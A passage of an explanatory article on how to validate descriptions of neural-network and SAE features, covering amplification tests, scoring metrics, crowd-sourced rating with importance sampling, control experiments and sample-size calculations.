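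To show what the model uses a feature for, a researcher has to change the feature and measure the effect on the output. A 2025 survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, describes such tests as the most rigorous available. They can reveal things that no set of activating inputs would. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* describes a feature that fires on sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying it makes the model more likely to write about war. The feature apparently helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither the activating sentences nor the effect of amplification would suggest alone.

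The same paper tests descriptions by amplifying a feature and two random features, then asking a language model judge which of the three resulting sets of text fits the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right 49 percent of the time with descriptions written from top examples, and 55 to 57 percent of the time with descriptions written from the words that the feature makes more likely. Descriptions from top examples were better at predicting which inputs activate a feature, and combining the two kinds of evidence worked best overall. Success on one test therefore doesn't show that a description would succeed on the other.

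Puri and colleagues measure the effect of amplification as

faithfulness = (R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

where R₀ is the share of the model's texts that contain the concept when the feature is set to zero, and R_max is the highest share at any strength they try. If the concept appears in 10 percent of texts at zero and in 40 percent at the best strength, the score is 0.3/0.9, or 0.33. Taking the highest of several results makes a lucky success more likely, so the score needs a comparison with random features tested in the same way.

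A large effect may also be unspecific. Barez and colleagues propose dividing a feature's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and several control behaviours. If removing a feature lowers accuracy at finding errors in code by 12 points and accuracy on each of three unrelated tasks by 1 point, its specificity is 12/(12 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 0.8. They also recommend removing randomly chosen components of the same size for comparison.

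Amplification often pushes a feature beyond its normal range. Mueller and colleagues instead set part of the model to the value it has on a different input, so that part takes only values that occur in normal use. They used this to test how well various methods find the variables a model relies on in a task. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons, and methods that learned from labelled examples did best. Features with clear labels may therefore still be poor tools for controlling the model's behaviour.

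### Scores that miss a wrong description

Even with the right samples, the choice of score matters. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 scores that researchers use or could use. They imagine a neuron and six photographs, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the first three, so the correct description is "pet". "Animal" also has perfect recall, and "dog" and "cat" also have perfect precision. A score that combines both is intersection over union (IoU):

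IoU = |A ∩ D| / |A ∪ D|

where A is the set of inputs that activate the neuron and D is the set that fits the description. It is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

The common practice of showing people only a neuron's top inputs and asking whether a description fits them measures only the description's recall on the neuron's strongest examples. The score is |A ∩ D| / |A|, where A is the set of top inputs and D is the set of all inputs that fit the description. No input outside A affects the score, so a description can be too broad and still get full marks. If the top inputs were all photographs of animals, for example, "animal" and "photograph" would both score perfectly.

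Oikarinen and colleagues designed two tests to find scores with this kind of problem. Both start from a correct list of the inputs that fit a neuron's description. The missing-labels test randomly removes about half of the list, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the list is about twice as long, which imitates a description that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests.

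The team ran the tests on neurons in vision and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 percent of the neurons in every version. The table shows how often some of the scores fell for neurons in real models.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
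| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |

AUC is the chance that a random activating input fits the description better than a random inactive one. Oikarinen and colleagues classify the forced-choice task from the nine-model image study as closely related to AUC, so high accuracy on that task is weak evidence that a description isn't too broad. AUPRC summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds.

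Most of the failures happen because features are rarely active. Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 100,000 inputs, and a description fits those 100 and another 100 on which the feature is inactive. The description still correctly excludes 99,800 of the 99,900 inactive inputs, so its balanced accuracy is 0.9995, almost the same as for a perfect description. Its F1 is 0.67 and its correlation with the feature's activity is about 0.71, both well below the perfect score of 1. Detection and fuzzing results reported as balanced accuracy can therefore look nearly perfect even when half of the inputs that fit the description don't activate the feature.

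Correlation is a good score only when the inputs are sampled in the right way. The version that failed took half of its inputs from the top of the neuron's activation range and half at random, as in the simulation test that Bills and colleagues introduced. Including so many top inputs makes the score more like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for neurons with high simulation scores.

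The team also tested the scores on neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in a classifier's output layer. Correlation over all inputs was best at ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones. It scored 0.88, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 for recall and 0.66 for correlation over top and random inputs.

The team describes passing both tests as a minimum requirement, not proof that a score is reliable. Cosine similarity passed, for instance, but it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. Testing a description on texts that a language model wrote from it also favours narrow descriptions, whichever score is used, as in He and colleagues' test. The clarity test in FADE has the same weakness, which is a good reason to report purity as well.

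### Measuring correlation with human raters

Using human raters to measure correlation over all inputs is expensive. Collecting three ratings for each of the 50,000 photographs in one standard ImageNet collection would cost about $600 per description. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to estimate the correlation from 90 photographs.

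Random sampling works badly because most concepts are rare. If 10 of 1,000 photographs show a lizard, a researcher estimating that share from a random sample of 20 will find no lizards about 82 percent of the time. Importance sampling selects informative photographs more often, then corrects the estimate for the uneven selection.

For example, a fast program might pick out 50 photographs that probably show lizards, including all 10 that do. The researcher draws 10 photographs from these 50 and 10 from the other 950. A photograph in the first group is ten times as likely to be drawn as it would be if all 20 were drawn at random from the full 1,000, so it gets a weight of 0.1. One in the second group is about half as likely, so it gets a weight of 1.9. The 10 photographs from the first group include two lizards on average, which makes the estimated share of photographs with lizards 2 × 0.1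 / 20, or 1 percent. If the program had missed a lizard, that photograph could still be drawn from the second group and would count for more, so the estimate would still be right on average.

The study used the image-text model SigLIP to estimate the concept in each photograph. It was more likely to sample a photograph if the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate were both far from average. This was about as accurate as random sampling but used a thirtieth as many photographs. Sampling by activation alone also helped, but less.

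The raters' mistakes were the other problem. The team compared raters' answers with the correct ImageNet labels for five neurons with simple concepts such as "lizard", and found an error rate of about 13 percent. When a concept is rare, that error rate means most of the photographs a rater marks are wrong. If 10 of 1,000 photographs showed lizards, a typical rater would correctly mark about 9 of them, but would also mark about 129 of the others.

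The team therefore combined the ratings using Bayes' rule. If a concept has a prior probability π of appearing in a photograph, and two raters both report seeing it, the probability that it is really there is

0.87²π / (0.87²π + 0.13²(1 − π))

The posterior probability is only 31 percent with a prior of 1 percent, but 98 percent with a prior of 50 percent. Using SigLIP's estimate as the prior for each photograph reduced the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five compared with averaging or majority vote.

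The full study covered 100 random neurons in each of two image classifiers and five methods of writing descriptions. With two raters per photograph, it cost $720. The team estimates that the older approach would have cost $108,000 for the same accuracy. The table gives the average correlation over both classifiers, first with a prior of 1 percent for every photograph and then with SigLIP's estimates as the prior.

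| Method | Same prior for all photographs | SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.165 | 0.224 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.137 | 0.184 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.112 | 0.128 |
| MAIA | 0.108 | 0.141 |
| INVERT | 0.101 | 0.142 |

Linear Explanations can describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, but the team limited it to one concept here. The method also used SigLIP to choose that concept, so the SigLIP prior may favour the method. It still came first without the prior, but by a smaller margin.

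Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA use language models to write detailed descriptions but did no better than simpler methods. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these descriptions are too specific to fit weaker activations because the methods concentrate on top-activating inputs. Linear Explanations was the only method of the five designed to fit the whole range of activations. The language-model methods were also less consistent, producing some very accurate descriptions and some poor ones. Oikarinen and colleagues expect that these methods might do better on SAE features.

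Even the best average correlation, 0.22, is low, since it means the description accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in a neuron's activation. Rating errors probably lower the correlation, and a single concept can't describe a polysemantic neuron well. In an automated version of the test, Linear Explanations with several concepts reached 0.35 on one of the classifiers.

### Controls to report

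In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested a very large number of places in its brain without correcting for chance, and found some whose activity appeared to predict the emotional content of the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, because many methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

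A control repeats the test with something important missing. If the full test scores clearly higher, that rules out one alternative explanation of the result.

| Control | What changes | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No references | The participant sees only the query items | Success from general knowledge or clues in the items |
| Uninformative references | Examples from the middle of the range replace the top ones | Success by elimination |
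| Shuffled descriptions | The judge gets another feature's description | Success that doesn't depend on the description's content |
| Random network | The whole procedure runs on a network with random weights | A pattern that exists without training |
| Best rule that ignores the explanation | A program answers using the items alone | Success that a shortcut could match |

The first two controls can give different baselines. People without reference images performed close to chance in Borowski and colleagues' experiment, but Colin and colleagues found that people could beat chance when only the top images were uninformative. A study that shows low-activating examples should therefore include both controls.

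Shuffling descriptions between features takes little effort with a machine judge, but it is a weak test. If the correct description is "contracts" and the shuffled one is "tree branches", a description that gets only the general subject right will still score much higher than the shuffled one. Swapping in the description of a similar feature, such as one for statutes, is a harder test of whether the details are right.

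Comparison with a random network shows how much of a result comes from the data and the network's design. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this comparison for BERT. Simple classifiers trained on the activations of any layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But they didn't do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on the activations of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The words themselves evidently carried enough information about sentiment for the classifiers to do this well.

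The paper calculates the p-value for such a comparison as

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are just enough for a test at the 5 percent level. Other versions of this control address narrower questions. Resetting one block of the network tests whether a result depends on what that block learned. Rotating a layer's activation space at random preserves the information but replaces each neuron with an arbitrary direction, so it tests whether a result depends on the neurons themselves. According to the paper, several of these controls need no retraining and require at most one extra run of the model.

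The last control matters because participants may not notice the best shortcut. In the experiment with covered photographs, the main-object rule did better than people, and in fuzzing tests, counting marked tokens could beat the language-model judges. A researcher should look for such a rule before collecting data, because they may be able to change the test items so that the rule no longer works.

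### How many trials a comparison needs

The experiment with covered photographs compared 67 percent accuracy with reference images to 60 percent without them. To detect a real difference of that size, a study needs roughly this many independent trials in each condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power (an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference). With accuracies of 0.67 and 0.60, the result is about 740. Halving the difference to 3.5 points would roughly quadruple that number.

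Real trials are rarely independent, because some participants are more careful than others and some features are easier. If each participant does m trials and the correlation between two answers from the same person is ρ, the required number of trials grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 trials per participant and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The study would then need about 1,440 trials, or 72 participants, in each condition.

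Shared features have a similar effect. If 740 trials cover only 18 features, each feature receives about 41 answers, and a correlation of 0.05 between answers about the same feature would triple the required number of trials. Using the same features in both conditions cancels part of this effect. But a result from 18 features may still not hold for others, however many people take part. Colin and colleagues found in their pilot study that adding features is better than adding repetitions for estimating a model's average score. Repetitions are necessary only for conclusions about individual features.

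### Measuring explanations by their use

Barez and colleagues propose two measures based on what people can do with an explanation. Explanation utility is the improvement in people's predictions over having no explanation, which was 7 percentage points in the experiment with covered photographs. Debugging utility applies the same comparison to fixing a model's errors:

debugging utility = P(error fixed with explanation) − P(error fixed without it)

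To measure how much feature labels help with debugging, researchers could give two groups of engineers a model that makes a known mistake, show the labels to only one group, and compare how often each group fixes the mistake.

Leavitt and Morcos use saliency maps to show why such tests are necessary. These maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's decision. Although the maps were popular and looked convincing, they didn't improve people's predictions of a network's answers in one experiment and helped only slightly in another. Some methods produced nearly the same maps after researchers had randomized the network's weights.

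Practical tests need controls too. Engineers might fix more errors because a list of labels prompts them to look harder, even if the labels are wrong. A third group given shuffled labels would show whether this happened. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that benchmarks of usefulness can also produce false positives if researchers report neither a control nor the uncertainty.

### The cost of checking millions of features

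An obvious objection to these standards is that they cost too much to apply to every feature. At the crowd-sourced study's price of $0.72 per description, checking one description for each of the 33.5 million features in Anthropic's largest 2024 SAE would cost about $24 million. That would cover only the correlation with human ratings, not tests that change the inputs or the features. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their full set of tests may be too expensive for large studies.

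Top-activating examples are easy to collect, because one pass over a dataset can find them for every feature. Researchers can also use them to form hypotheses, which they need before designing a controlled edit or choosing a rival description. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an indispensable first step, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements.

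This is a good reason not to demand full validation of every label in a catalogue, but it doesn't make the untested labels more reliable. The catalogue's developers can estimate how reliable the labels are by testing a random sample. With 400 labels, they could estimate the share that pass to within about 5 percentage points, whether the catalogue has a million features or 50 million, and the tests would cost about $300 at the same price. Researchers can then save the more expensive tests for the few features that a conclusion depends on, such as the "strategic manipulation" feature that Anthropic reported next to a transcript of its model's behaviour.
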